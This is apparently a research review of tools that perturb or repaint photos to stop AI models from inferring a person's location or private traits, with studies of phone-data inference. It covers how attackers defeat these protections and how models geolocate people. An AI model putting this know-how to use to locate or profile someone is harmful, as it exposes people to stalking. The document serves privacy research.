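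All seven models correctly located two of the photos despite the perturbation, and both photos contained large, readable text that named the place. Zhang and colleagues say they did not design ReasonBreak to stop models from reading text, and that doing so would probably require visible changes. This is a serious gap, since most of GeoTrace's explanations for its most precise answers cited signs.

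### The diffusion method of September 2026

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, use one to hide a photo's location. Their software partly converts the photo into noise, then restores it with Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. During restoration, it uses gradients from GeoCLIP, a model trained to match photos with coordinates, to move the generator's compressed representation of the picture towards a decoy location. The loss also penalises grain and shifted edges. The method can slightly change shapes and textures, and it sets no fixed limit on how much each pixel can change.

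On a subset of DoxBench, with Australia's capital as the decoy, GPT-5's average error rose from about 20 to 198 km, and the share of photos it placed within 1 km of the true location fell from 20 per cent to zero. It still placed about a fifth within 25 km. Every location it gave was within 750 km of the right one, so the decoy made GPT-5 less accurate but never led it to choose a location in Australia.

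It is unclear how many photos this result is based on. Wang and colleagues say the subset is the 150 "most fragile" images, but all the percentages for the untreated photos are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests there were 30. The percentages for a Chinese decoy are multiples of one twelfth. The Australian figures don't match either 30 or 150 photos tested once, though they could be averages over several runs.

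The strength of a zero-hit result depends on the number of photos tested. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no hits in n photos is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. Zero hits in 150 photos would make a true rate above 2 per cent unlikely, but with 30 photos the rate could still be almost 10 per cent. Results from a subset chosen for its fragility are also weak evidence about everyday photos.

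In larger sets of photos, accuracy also fell, but not to zero. For DoxBench photos of private spaces with people in them, the share that GPT-5 located within 1 km fell from 19.09 to 2.28 per cent. For about 100 similar photos without people, it fell from 20.79 to 3.96 per cent. Protection was weaker at city level, where GPT-5 still placed 33 per cent of the first set and 63 per cent of the second within 25 km. In the second set, the average error rose from 14 to 83 km but the median rose only from 8 to 15 km, so a few large errors account for much of the increase in the average.

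The same study compared several methods on the photos with people. M-Attack, a general-purpose method, pushes a photo's embedding towards that of a picture taken somewhere else. Each cell gives the share of photos placed within 1 km of their true location, then within 25 km.

| Protection | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.09% / 59.25% | 19.39% / 56.82% | 18.18% / 61.06% |
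| GeoShield | 10.00% / 48.18% | 17.12% / 50.91% | 14.85% / 56.06% |
| ReasonBreak | 9.70% / 43.34% | 10.46% / 40.46% | 7.12% / 51.82% |
| M-Attack | 8.34% / 32.58% | 10.46% / 39.70% | 13.79% / 40.91% |
| Diffusion method | 2.28% / 33.18% | 2.28% / 35.61% | 3.03% / 46.37% |

The diffusion method is clearly the best at hiding the street. At 25 km, M-Attack did slightly better on GPT-5 and clearly better on Gemini, although Wang and colleagues call the diffusion method consistently better at that distance also.

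Part of the advantage within 1 km may come from making signs unreadable, so that they no longer reveal the street. The researchers acknowledge that their method does not preserve small text well. Running photos through the same generator without a decoy would show how much the decoy adds.

The method takes about two minutes per photo on a powerful graphics card, three times as long as GeoShield. It needs less than 3 GB of graphics memory and no commercial model, so a user could run it without sending the original to anyone. Three evaluators rated the results above 4.85 out of 5 for naturalness. Wang and colleagues concede that changes this subtle are not enough to hide a state or country, and offer visible repainting for that instead.

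### Other private attributes

*Who Can See Through You?* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to eight attributes, including income, health, occupation and marital status. AdvShield, by Jin and colleagues, aims for replies of "Unknown" rather than wrong answers. Its loss makes the model more likely to give that reply to private questions and less likely to give it to ordinary ones. Ideally, a model shown the kitchen photo could still name the aubergines but not the illness.

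The test used 522 photos, with 2,709 private and 4,149 ordinary questions. Protection reduced the share of private questions that InstructBLIP, an open model, answered from 93.55 to 13.55 per cent, while the share of ordinary questions it answered fell only from 96.97 to 94.68 per cent. Without the second part of the loss function, another model, BLIP2, answered only 74.75 per cent of the ordinary questions instead of 90.53 per cent.

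These figures count all answers, right or wrong, and apply to the model for which the software computed the perturbation. On private questions that the software had not used, InstructBLIP's answer rate rose to 31.57 per cent. The protection largely disappeared on other models, transferring only weakly between BLIP2 and the closely related InstructBLIP. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this and leave transfer to future work. For now, AdvShield protects a photo only if the user knows which model the recipient will choose and can compute gradients on it, so it cannot protect photos from the large commercial assistants.

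### Private photos as training data

DP2-VL, a method by Miao and colleagues, addresses a different attack. Someone collects photos of a person, captions them with the person's name, partner or pets, and further trains (fine-tunes) an open model on this small set. Anyone who later shows the model a new photo of the person can learn their name.

DP2-VL perturbs the photos before the attacker collects them. It pushes each photo's embedding, z, towards its opposite, −z, so the model learns to connect the name with a displaced version of the face. New, unperturbed photos lie elsewhere in the embedding space, so the model does not connect them with the name.

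When the attacker trained the open model LLaVA on unprotected photos, the model identified the person in 94 per cent of tests. When DP2-VL had protected every training photo, the figure fell to 2 per cent. It was 51 per cent when DP2-VL had protected 80 per cent of the photos, and 85 per cent when it had protected 20 per cent. Few people could protect every photo of themselves, because old posts remain online and friends publish their own pictures of them.

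Miao and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity. They also report success on two other models, but they computed a new perturbation for each. Their results show that the method works on several models, but they don't show that a single protected photo is safe from all of them.

### Compression and removal

Platforms routinely shrink and compress photos, which can destroy a perturbation's fine patterns. One countermeasure is to blur, crop or resize the image at random while computing the perturbation, so that only changes that survive these edits remain. DP2-VL does this. Slight resizing barely weakened its protection, but a moderate blur raised the identification rate from 2 to 32 per cent. Miao and colleagues note that after heavy blurring the model tended to repeat what it had learned whatever the picture showed, so some of those answers may not reflect real recognition.

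GeoShield kept GPT-4o's errors well above normal across a range of compression and blur settings. However, Liu and colleagues had first reduced the photos to 640 by 640 pixels, about a thirtieth of the pixels in a 12-megapixel photo. They also found that older methods weakened quickly as images grew larger, so this result may not hold for newer assistants that read phone photos at full resolution.

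Wang and colleagues resized photos protected by the diffusion method to 1,080 pixels and compressed them. They conclude that this slightly strengthened the protection, since average errors rose. But the share of guesses within 1 km also rose, from zero to 3.33 per cent for GPT-5 and to 10 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. If the subset had 30 photos, those shares amount to one photo and three photos respectively, too few to show whether the protection became stronger or weaker.

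An attacker can also remove perturbations deliberately. Most experience with this comes from Glaze and Nightshade, tools that artists use against AI image generators. Glaze hinders imitation of an artist's style, while Nightshade corrupts what a generator learns from the picture. LightShed, a removal tool from 2025, relies on the fact that anyone can download such software. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) explains that an attacker can protect any number of clean images and train a network on the pairs to extract the perturbation, which the attacker then subtracts. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), LightShed also gives a score for whether an image is protected, so an attacker could pick out the images that need cleaning.

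Removal may not require special training. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* reports that ordinary image-editing models can outperform removal tools trained on such pairs. The Glaze team responded to earlier removal methods with version 2.1, which it described as more resistant, and noted that removal lowers image quality. *GLEAN* (2024) reports promising results in removing that version's perturbations too. The loss of quality protects art better than location privacy, because a stalker looking for an address does not need the clean image that an imitator wants.

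These tools targeted artists' protections, so they do not show how well a purpose-built remover would work against GeoShield. The diffusion method has been tested directly against DiffPure, a general remover that adds noise to an image and then takes it away. DiffPure cut GPT-5's average error from 194 to 50 km and Claude's from 135 to 43 km. Wang and colleagues respond that the predictions still moved more than those for unprotected photos. They suggest including the removal step when computing the perturbation, but have not yet tested this.

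### When better models arrive

Users cannot update copies of a photo that other people have saved, so a perturbation has to withstand every model that anyone may later use on them. An attacker can wait for a better model. GeoShield's results show that protection can fade quickly. On street views, it cut the share of photos that Claude 3.5 located to within 1 km to nearly zero, but on everyday photos it lowered Claude Opus 4.5's rate only from 19.39 to 17.12 per cent. The newer model does not account for all of that difference, because the photos also differed, but Wang and colleagues also observe that GeoShield is less effective against models with stronger reasoning.

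They respond to this problem by testing stronger attackers. In one trial, GPT-5.4 combined the answers of five models and placed 10 per cent of protected photos within 1 km, compared with 16.67 per cent of unprotected ones, so most of the street-level protection was gone. In another, it combined Claude's analyses of three photos taken close together and placed 44 per cent of protected sets within 25 km, compared with 87.5 per cent of unprotected sets. The average error was still 117 km with protection, compared with 5 km without it.

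These attackers were not the strongest possible; GeoTrace, which has more effective prompts, appeared a month later. Wang and colleagues list dedicated text readers, adaptive cropping and repeated questioning as threats they have not yet addressed, and they offer no guarantee against an attacker who knows their method and optimises against it.

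## Rewriting the revealing details: VeilLens and GeoShift

Unlike a perturbation, inpainting removes a clue such as a street sign from the photo. Software marks the region and an image generator paints something else there, so no model can read the original sign in the shared copy. VeilLens, which Jin and colleagues presented in November 2026, uses inpainting mostly to cover clues with neutral content. GeoShift, which Shi and colleagues presented in October 2026 alongside the GeoTrace attack, uses it to alter clues so that they suggest the photo was taken somewhere else.

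### How VeilLens edits a photo

The user first decides how much the photo may reveal. For location, VeilLens offers five levels: block (0.5 km), street (1 km), neighbourhood (5 km), city (10 km) and region (100 km). Someone who chooses city-level protection is willing to let viewers recognise the region, but not the city or anything more precise.

A vision-language model, GPT-5 by default, then lists the clues that would reveal more than this. For each clue, it gives a short description of the object, the revealing details, the neutral details worth keeping, and a reason. In one example, a gate's medieval style points to Bonn, but its rounded arch and aged stone could be found in many places.

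Next, VeilLens finds each object in the picture. An object detector searches for the description, and a second program traces the object's outline to produce a mask. The detector found the right object in 89 per cent of cases when the description was a short phrase such as "yellow stop sign beside road", compared with 76 per cent for free-form explanations and 64 per cent for bare labels such as "sign". In a run on 100 street photos, it found 326 of the 366 clues in the first round. The other 40 stayed in the photos unless a later round found them.

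The user sees each clue with its mask and the reason for hiding it, and can reject any edit. A version of Stable Diffusion then repaints the accepted regions one at a time, guided by the list of neutral details and an estimate of the scene's depth so that the new content fits its surroundings.

Finally, GPT-5 examines the edited photo. If the model can still infer too much, VeilLens temporarily blanks out the regions it has already handled, so the model has to look for clues elsewhere, and the process starts again. If no new clues are found, VeilLens searches enlarged sections of the photo. When it runs out of clues or reaches the maximum number of rounds, it returns the latest version and warns the user that it could not confirm the protection.

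### A score for combined risks

VeilLens can also protect personal information in general, using the Compositional Privacy Risk Taxonomy (CPRT) from Tsaprazlis and colleagues, which sorts 22 attributes into four levels.

| Level | What it covers | Attributes | Weight of each | Score range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identifies someone alone, such as a recognisable face or a passport | 3 | 330 | 0.711 to 1 |
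| 2 | Sensitive or easily linked to a person, such as a full name or a prescription | 10 | 30 | 0.514 to 0.711 |
| 3 | Identifying in combination, such as age or location clues | 5 | 5 | 0.292 to 0.514 |
| 4 | Usually harmless, such as possessions or people in the background | 4 | 1 | 0 to 0.292 |

One attribute always outweighs everything on the levels below it. All the attributes on levels 2 to 4 add up to 329, one less than a single attribute on level 1. The highest level present determines the range, and the other attributes determine the position within it:

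score = b + (t − b) · √((s − w) / (m − w)).

Here b and t are the bottom and top of the range, s is the sum of the weights of all attributes present, w is the weight of one attribute on the highest level present, and m is the largest sum possible without any attribute from a higher level.

Suppose the only listed items in the kitchen photo are a prescription with no name on it, some location clues and an ordinary document. Then s is 30 + 5 + 1 = 36, w is 30 and m is 329, so the score is about 0.54. Repainting the prescription lowers the score to 0.34. Repainting every location clue instead lowers it only to 0.53, although that edit would matter more to someone hiding from a stalker.

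CPRT counts all location clues as one attribute, so painting over the tram stop but leaving the church tower would not change the score. It therefore measures how sensitive the visible attributes are, but not how many households still match them. Tsaprazlis and colleagues acknowledge that attributes on the same level can differ in how much they help identify someone, and that some combinations are riskier than others.

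In the VeilLens tests, models estimated the score themselves using a description of the four levels. Jin and colleagues set VeilLens to hide attributes on levels 1 and 2 in 500 photos. GPT-5.2's average estimate fell from 0.314 to 0.161, and about half of the photos needed no edits.

The estimates were probably too low to begin with, since the formula gives the untouched photos an average of 0.484. Tsaprazlis and colleagues also found that when they told Gemini 3 Flash to treat the faces in a set of high-risk photos as anonymised, it often scored medical scenes near zero unless the prompt explained the levels. Repainting a face may therefore lower a model's estimate by more than it lowers the risk. Estimates of the remaining risk can also differ between models. After VeilLens hid an international driving permit, GPT-5.2 scored the photo 0.38 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored it zero.

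### Blurring, noise, perturbation and rewriting compared

Jin and colleagues compared several defences against location inference on 500 street images from Cityscapes, a public collection of dashboard-camera pictures. The images came from 20 cities, 18 of them German. They set VeilLens to city-level protection and used four attackers, of which Gemini 3.1 Pro was the strongest. The table shows the share of photos that Gemini 3.1 Pro located within each distance.

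| Protection | Within 0.5 km | Within 1 km | Within 10 km | Within 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.2% | 55.2% | 74.4% | 87.2% |
| Text blurred | 37.6% | 50.2% | 70.0% | 82.4% |
| Random noise | 28.0% | 41.8% | 57.8% | 74.6% |
| GeoShield | 25.2% | 36.8% | 49.8% | 66.8% |
| One-shot editing by GPT-Image-2 | 17.4% | 23.8% | 38.2% | 50.4% |
| VeilLens | 14.6% | 23.2% | 36.4% | 52.8% |

Blurring text barely helped, presumably because the buildings and street furniture were still sharp. Crude noise, which replaced one pixel in ten with a value from a blurred copy, did almost as well as GeoShield's carefully computed perturbation.

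VeilLens has only a small lead over GPT-Image-2, OpenAI's image editor, which received a single instruction to hide the location. At 0.5 km the difference is 14 photos out of 500, which could be due to chance, and at 100 km GPT-Image-2 did slightly better. VeilLens has a clearer advantage in how little of the photo it alters. On a subset of 100 images, it changed about a fifth of the pixels, whereas GPT-Image-2 regenerated almost the whole picture. VeilLens also shows the user what it changed and why.

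More than half of the photos could still be located to within 100 km, but the city-level setting is designed to keep regional clues. The 10 km column is the fairer test, and VeilLens missed its own target there for more than a third of the photos. It did better on 200 street photos from cities around the world, where it cut the share that Gemini 3 Flash located to within 0.5 km from 14.5 to 4.5 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for GeoShield.

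Repeating the process makes photos considerably harder to locate. On a 100-image subset, hits within 1 km fell from 29 per cent to 13 per cent after one round, 8 per cent after two and 5 per cent after three. The starting figure is well below the 55.2 per cent in the table, so these results probably come from a weaker attacker than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In *GeoEdit*, Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested their own editing system on 1,553 everyday photos without landmarks. GPT-5.1 located 29.6 per cent of the original photos to within 1 km. That share fell to 18.3 per cent after one-shot editing, 3.1 per cent after GeoShield and 2.6 per cent after GeoEdit. GeoShield protected location almost as well as GeoEdit and far better than one-shot editing, the reverse of the result on Cityscapes. The two teams used different photos and editors, so neither ranking is likely to hold everywhere.

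GeoShield did far worse on appearance. Two human judges preferred the original to GeoShield's version in every direct comparison. One preferred GeoEdit's version to the original in 43 per cent of comparisons, and the other in 38 per cent. Yan and colleagues also report that GeoShield's images scored 0.267 for similarity to the originals, against 0.944 for GeoEdit. That measure is unfair to GeoShield because it compares CLIP embeddings, which GeoShield is designed to change.

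Jin and colleagues report their largest reductions for another task, working out how two people in a photo know each other. Four models picked the right one of six categories, such as friends, family or colleagues, for 67.5 to 73.1 per cent of 1,109 pairs. With protection, they were right for 4.1 to 5.8 per cent, a relative drop of more than 92 per cent. However, the researchers took each person's position from the dataset and anonymised the faces directly, so this did not test finding and repainting subtle clues.

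The low figures are also odd, because always answering "professional" would be right for 36 per cent of the pairs. The models may often have given no usable answer once the faces were gone, even though clothes, posture and surroundings could still have provided clues.

### Why GeoShift adds false clues

Painting over one clue in a photo leaves the others visible. In *GeoCloak*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by editing the same clue in different ways in each of 172 photos. OpenAI's o3 named the right city for 28.64 per cent of the untouched photos. Covering the clue with a white patch lowered this to 25.41 per cent, and blurring it to 23.96 per cent. GeoCloak's method lowered it to 9.35 per cent, but had the advantage of making three edited versions and keeping the one that moved o3's own guess furthest.

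The protection depended on the kind of edit. Removing the clue worked hardly better than the white patch, and o3 still got 22.13 per cent of cities right. It got 15.39 per cent right when the clue was replaced and 13.24 per cent when a misleading clue was added. In one example, the software erased a Tiffany shopfront from a photo of Columbus, Ohio, and the model still named Columbus. After the software added a plaque to the Cuban writer José Martí, the model named Coral Gables in Florida.

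GeoShift builds on the same effect, but chooses the false place more carefully. A vision-language model first identifies features of the photo that are hard to change, such as climate, terrain, vegetation and how densely built the area is. It picks a distant place that shares these features, then plans how to edit a few small clues so that they support the false place. An image editor, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, makes the edits.

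GeoShift altered a photo of a tall ship in San Diego to suggest Sydney instead. It changed the ship's name from Surprise to Endeavour, "Berkeley" to "Sydney" and "California" to "Australia", and replaced the American flag with an Australian one. It also added a faint watermark with a Sydney location and a date, which changes a pixel's brightness by at most 8 levels.

A simple calculation shows why the false place should resemble the real one. If both places are equally likely at first and the clues are independent, then

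log₂(odds of San Diego against Sydney) = Σ log₂(P(clue | San Diego) / P(clue | Sydney)).

A sunny harbour is about equally likely in both cities, so it adds roughly zero bits. A sign that is 1,024 times more likely in Sydney subtracts ten bits. If GeoShift had chosen Reykjavik, the sunshine and palm trees would have outweighed the sign. The method is weaker against an attacker who suspects that the sign is fake, because they can ignore it.

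In the main test, Gemini 3 Flash planned the edits and attackers used the GeoTrace prompts on 525 photos. The share of guesses within 1 km of the true location fell from 25.71 to 3.81 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash as the attacker, and from 16.95 to 2.48 per cent with GPT-5-mini. Gemini's median error grew from about 9 km to 1,156 km. Compressing or resizing the protected photos made little difference.

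Shi and colleagues also tested simpler edits against GPT-5-mini. When clues were painted over, the model still located 10.86 per cent of photos within 1 km and 44 per cent within 25 km, down from 48.38 per cent without protection. One-shot editing towards the same false place reduced the share located within 25 km to 33.9 per cent, but distorted the pictures much more. With GeoShift, that share was 9.14 per cent.

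GeoEdit's results suggest that false clues are not always necessary. It mostly removes or neutralises details, yet it cut the share of GPT-5.1's guesses that fell within 25 km of the true location from 61.9 to 5.7 per cent. One of the rules it derived from its own successful edits is to erase small features, such as plants and debris, rather than add new ones, because additions can create new regional clues.

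Repeated testing may explain this. GeoEdit checks its edits against a model that tries to locate the photo. When Yan and colleagues switched this check off, the typical error in locating the edited photos fell from 3,646 to 1,482 km. They call these figures medians, but the figure for the full system cannot be one, because more than half of the guesses fell within 2,500 km of the true location. The comparison still suggests that a system has to try to locate its own edited photos, whichever kind of edit it mostly makes.

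### Attackers who know of the defence

Shi and colleagues tested three attacks designed with GeoShift in mind. The first had the model judge the scene by its overall appearance and pay less attention to small details. This raised Gemini 3 Flash's hits within 1 km from 3.81 to 5.71 per cent and slightly lowered GPT-5-mini's.

In the second attack, each model named three possible places, and the attempt was a hit if any of them was right. Hits within 1 km rose to 9.02 per cent for Gemini and 5.14 per cent for GPT-5-mini. Within 25 km, GPT-5-mini's hits rose from 9.14 to 27.05 per cent. Shi and colleagues call this a weaker standard of success, but it seems realistic, because a stalker can use street-level imagery to check all three places.

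The third attack told the model to look for clues that contradict each other and discard the suspicious ones. It raised the share of photos Gemini located within 200 km from 21.52 to 31.84 per cent, and helped GPT-5-mini less. The attacking models sometimes detected contradictions without this instruction. Under the ordinary attack, Gemini still located 20 protected photos within 1 km. Shi and colleagues attribute 65 per cent of the failures to the model detecting and discounting the edits, and 35 per cent to scenes too distinctive for small edits to disguise.

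Extra edits did not make up for this. Photos that still revealed the street had received slightly more generated edits on average (2.22) than photos whose apparent location had moved by more than 200 km (1.94). They probably contained more clues originally, and each generated edit has to be consistent with everything left in the photo.

### Clues that the checking model misses

VeilLens stops when GPT-5 can no longer infer too much, but another model may infer more, and the results for the four attackers suggest that this happens. For GPT-5.2, a close relative of GPT-5, VeilLens cut the rate of hits within 0.5 km from 11.4 to 1.2 per cent, a reduction of about 90 per cent. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the reduction was only 64 per cent.

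The 100-photo runs are consistent with this. VeilLens reached its round limit on only 18 photos, but Gemini 3 Flash placed 23 of the protected photos within 5 km. GPT-5 had probably cleared some photos that Gemini could still locate.

Clues that GPT-5 overlooked, such as a roof tile or a type of kerb, will become more dangerous because future models may recognise them. The newest attacker in these tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is already a generation old. A user who wants a margin of safety could choose a stricter setting than they need, though this would cause more visible changes.

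### Where the unprotected photo goes

Jin and colleagues assume that VeilLens runs in a trusted environment that does not leak the original photo. The default set-up does not meet this condition because, like GeoShield, it sends the unprotected photo to OpenAI. Each photo takes 10 to 20 calls to GPT-5. GeoShift has the same problem even when a local model plans the edits, because it still has to send the photo to Google's image editor.

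To avoid this, Jin and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with Qwen3.5-122B, an open model they ran on their own hardware. It was much worse at geolocation, with a median error of 95 km on 100 untouched Cityscapes photos, compared with 3 km for GPT-5. It was also overconfident, with high confidence ratings for 73 per cent of the photos and low ratings for none.

Even so, it provided useful protection. Gemini 3 Flash located 51 per cent of the untouched photos to within 1 km. That fell to 28 per cent with GeoShield, 24 per cent with the Qwen version of VeilLens and 13 per cent with the GPT-5 version. The test used only 100 photos, so the Qwen version's lead over GeoShield and its gap to the GPT-5 version could both be due to chance. The two VeilLens versions had similar average CPRT scores for general privacy risk, at 0.158 for Qwen and 0.143 for GPT-5.

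GeoShift worked less well when a smaller local model planned the edits. When Qwen3-VL-30B planned them, Gemini 3 Flash located 9.33 per cent of photos to within 1 km, compared with 3.81 per cent when Gemini planned them. The pictures also changed more visibly with Qwen3-VL-30B.

The local version of VeilLens is not yet practical for most people. The compressed model takes up 71 GB and ran on a workstation graphics card, where it took about 21 minutes per round to analyse 100 photos, compared with under five for GPT-5. Smaller models may be able to do part of the work. Tsaprazlis and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on many home computers, to estimate CPRT scores. Its average error of 0.14 matched that of Gemini 3 Flash. It could at least warn users about a risky photo without sending the photo anywhere.

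### Whether people want edited photos

Jin and colleagues showed 25 people eight examples of protected photos, with the originals, the edits and the reasons for those edits. Across the six location examples, participants preferred to share the protected version in 106 of 150 responses (70.7 per cent). Thirteen of the 25 rated their willingness to use VeilLens at 6 or 7 out of 7. Many were surprised by how much the originals revealed.

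The study is small, and participants chose right after reading what a model could infer from each original, which probably made the protected version more attractive. They also judged examples the researchers prepared. Someone who had been at the scene would notice a missing shop sign more easily and might mind it more.

*Imago Obscura* (2025), a study of another AI assistant for privacy edits, found such reluctance. Some participants accepted minor edits but rejected any that changed the photo's meaning, and accepted generated replacements only if they looked realistic. Current systems vary in how realistic their edits look. In a test by Xu and colleagues, 20 people judged 85.4 per cent of GeoCloak's images natural, compared with 98.1 per cent of the originals and 2.4 per cent of images with a strong perturbation.

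But the more realistic an edit is, the more it can mislead people it was never meant to fool. Pataranutaporn and Archiwaranguprok (2024), in *Synthetic Human Memories*, warn that edited pictures can change what people remember. In one of their scenarios, a camera app automatically removes bystanders and keeps no original. The owner later checks the photo for evidence of a possible crime, remembers the scene as the picture shows it, and gives false testimony.

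Keeping the original in a private folder would largely solve this for the owner, but not for other viewers. A friend may assume the Australian flag is genuine, and a journalist who finds the picture years later may get its date and location wrong. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that others could use the same technique to manipulate what a picture appears to show, and someone could use it to fake an alibi.

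The objection applies more strongly to GeoShift than to VeilLens, because a sign changed to read "Sydney" gives viewers false information, while a blank sign only withholds it. GeoShift's false locations are also real places where other people live. If the edits were specific enough to suggest a particular street, a stalker could go to a stranger's home.

A label stating that AI has altered the photo would be fairer to viewers, but it would also give an attacker reason to distrust the clues in it. In the third attack on GeoShift, a model that looked for planted clues located about 10 percentage points more photos within 200 km, which gives some idea of how much protection a label could remove. VeilLens would probably lose less, because it mostly leaves out evidence and does not depend on anyone believing a false clue.

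### Several photos of the same place

All of these systems edit one photo at a time, but people often post several from the same balcony or holiday. VeilLens might paint over a shop sign in one picture and miss it in another, where it appears at an angle. *MultiPriv* found that models link clues across images, so the second photo could reveal what was hidden in the first.

GeoShift may also move one photo to Sydney and the next to Cape Town. An attacker who sees both then knows that at least one location is false, and can look for what the two scenes have in common. Shi and colleagues propose choosing one false place for all photos from a location and keeping the edits consistent, but they have not built this. Jin and colleagues also leave video and previously shared photos to future work.

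Consistency would not help if a friend's picture or an old post shows the same terrace unedited. Anyone who finds both versions can compare them and see which details the user wanted to hide.

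## Access to a phone's photos: the Priva-See study

The tools that repaint clues work on a photo someone has already decided to share, but an app that a user allows to read their phone's photo library may receive thousands of pictures and screenshots that nobody has checked or edited. In September 2026, a team led by Harvard University researchers published a study of what an app could infer from photos and other data on people's phones.

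### How Priva-See worked

Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) built a research app called Priva-See for their study *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, and 465 adults in the United States installed it on their own phones. The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, and received $15 each. The app asked for their photos, calendar, contacts and current location, and on iPhones, their reminders. Participants could restrict what they shared, but had to provide at least 10 photos and 30 contacts.

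Priva-See uploaded only 10 photos per person and looked for revealing ones. It favoured screenshots, favourites and folders with names such as "private" or "secret". It also read the coordinates stored in photos, and treated the most common location as the user's home and the places furthest away as possible holidays or other notable events. If the 10 photos included receipts or identity documents, the app sharpened them to make the text easier to read.

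Two open models then analysed the data on a university computer cluster, Llama 3.2 Vision 90B for the photos and Llama 3.3 70B for the rest. The researchers instructed them to make inferences about sensitive subjects such as politics, relationships and health, and to give reasons. A final step selected the five inferences per person that seemed most sensitive, specific and likely to be right. Participants waited less than three minutes on average, then rated how accurate each inference was and how comfortable they were with it.

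### What the models inferred

Participants rated 48.8 per cent of the inferences as accurate and 16.7 per cent as somewhat accurate. They rated 13.1 per cent as somewhat inaccurate and 17.8 per cent as extremely inaccurate, and were neutral about the rest. About a quarter of the inferences concerned location and 17.4 per cent concerned finances. Medical conditions accounted for 8.5 per cent, or 198 inferences, and mental health for 2.6 per cent.

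Some of the accurate inferences came from photos. A picture of an insurance card revealed the policy number and the model of the car. An ultrasound image and a picture of a website about prenatal care suggested that the user was expecting a child. The model inferred from a photo of an identity card that the user lived in a residential correctional facility.

Many inferences were about people who had not installed the app. Almost a quarter referred to "you or someone close to you", and 9.6 per cent concerned the user's family or relationships. For example, one participant's calendar revealed that a sister-in-law was pregnant.

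Wrong assumptions about income were the most common error, making up a third of the inaccuracies. The models sometimes assumed that someone in a wealthy area was wealthy. In another 11.9 per cent of cases, they attached a correct fact to the wrong person. For example, a model took the person beside a horse in one user's photos to be the user, when it was the user's daughter. Radway and colleagues point out that advertisers can still profit from such nearly correct inferences.

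### How much the ratings show

Participants' ratings are an imperfect measure of how accurate the inferences were. Some inferences referred to "you or someone close to you", which made them more likely to be true than if they had referred to the user alone. Others were vague enough to fit many people, such as the description of a suburban homeowner with a moderate to high income who probably had dependents. The study had no control in which people rated inferences about somebody else, which would have shown how many statements fit almost anyone.

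Radway and colleagues compare their results with an earlier finding that data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information, were right about people's gender and age group only 24.4 per cent of the time. This comparison favours Priva-See because the brokers had to put each person in a fixed category, whereas Priva-See could choose what to infer and discard its weaker guesses.

The study also provides less evidence about photos than one might assume from its overall figures. The models cited photos in only 15.1 per cent of their 2,325 explanations, compared with 36.3 per cent for location, partly because the app sent 10 photos but up to 5,000 contacts and 5,000 calendar entries and reminders. These explanations may also be unreliable. Many of the most striking examples came from screenshots, in which the model mainly had to read text, which is easier than drawing conclusions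 from objects in the background of a holiday photo.

Models of this kind also tend to report too many private attributes. In *Which Private Attributes Do VLMs Agree On and Predict Well?*, Hrynenko, Baranouskaya and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models on 8,000 photos. One was an 11-billion-parameter version of the model that examined Priva-See's photos. The models rarely missed a private attribute but often reported ones that human annotators had not marked. The researchers then checked a sample of cases where all three models disagreed with the annotator. The models were right in 64 per cent of the age group cases, because the annotator had overlooked the attribute, but in only 18 per cent of the gender cases. They often mistook statues and drawings for people.

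### Why the researchers call it a lower bound

Radway and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on what a large company could infer. They limited the upload to 10 photos because they had only eight graphics processors and about three minutes per participant. They also used general-purpose models from 2024, which were well behind the best models by the time the study appeared. A company could train a newer model for the purpose and analyse a whole library over several weeks. Priva-See first examined each type of data separately, so it may also have missed connections between types, such as between a photo and a calendar entry.

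This argument is convincing about the range of facts a company could discover, but less so about the accuracy figure of 48.8 per cent, because Priva-See selected promising photos and then the five most promising inferences. A company that drew a thousand conclusions about each user might be wrong more often. The study shows that the permissions many apps request would give advertisers the data to analyse photo libraries in this way, but not that advertisers already do so.

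### What photos reveal by themselves

An older study, *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues, 2024), tests what photos alone contribute. The researchers collected pictures from Reddit, mostly of rooms, pets and places rather than people. They worked out what they could about each person who had posted a picture, searching the web where necessary, and dropped any conclusion that the person's comments contradicted. This left 554 labels covering eight attributes, including age, occupation and place of residence.

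GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading vision model, matched 77.6 per cent of the labels. It still matched 76.4 per cent when no part of a person was visible. It did best on sex, at 94.5 per cent, and worst on income, at 46.3 per cent. For place of residence, it scored 87 per cent when naming the right country was enough, but 58.4 per cent when it had to be as precise as the label, which often gave a city or state.

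The labels covered only attributes that a person had already inferred, so these figures do not measure how much an average photo reveals. They show that a model could infer most of what a patient investigator could. Labelling the pictures took about 40 hours and cost $1,400, while GPT-4V processed them in five minutes for $12. Tömekçe and colleagues also found that generally more capable models tended to infer more, so current models would probably score higher than those from 2024.

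### Linking several photos

*MultiPriv*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests whether a model can connect clues from several images to one person. The researchers invented 40 people and created 10 images and a written profile for each. One of them, Jack, has a home address, a flight from Shanghai to New York, a car number plate and a chest X-ray. Some questions ask whether two images belong to the same person. Others require several steps, such as linking a face to a location and then to a name.

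The table gives the overall score for these reasoning tasks in English and Chinese, followed by two of the English results. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | Overall | Matching details to the right person | Chains of several steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | 0.874 | 0.889 | 0.878 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 0.871 | 0.843 | 0.858 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.825 | 0.889 | 0.783 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.807 | 0.866 | 0.819 |
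| GPT-5 | 0.509 | 0.559 | 0.328 |

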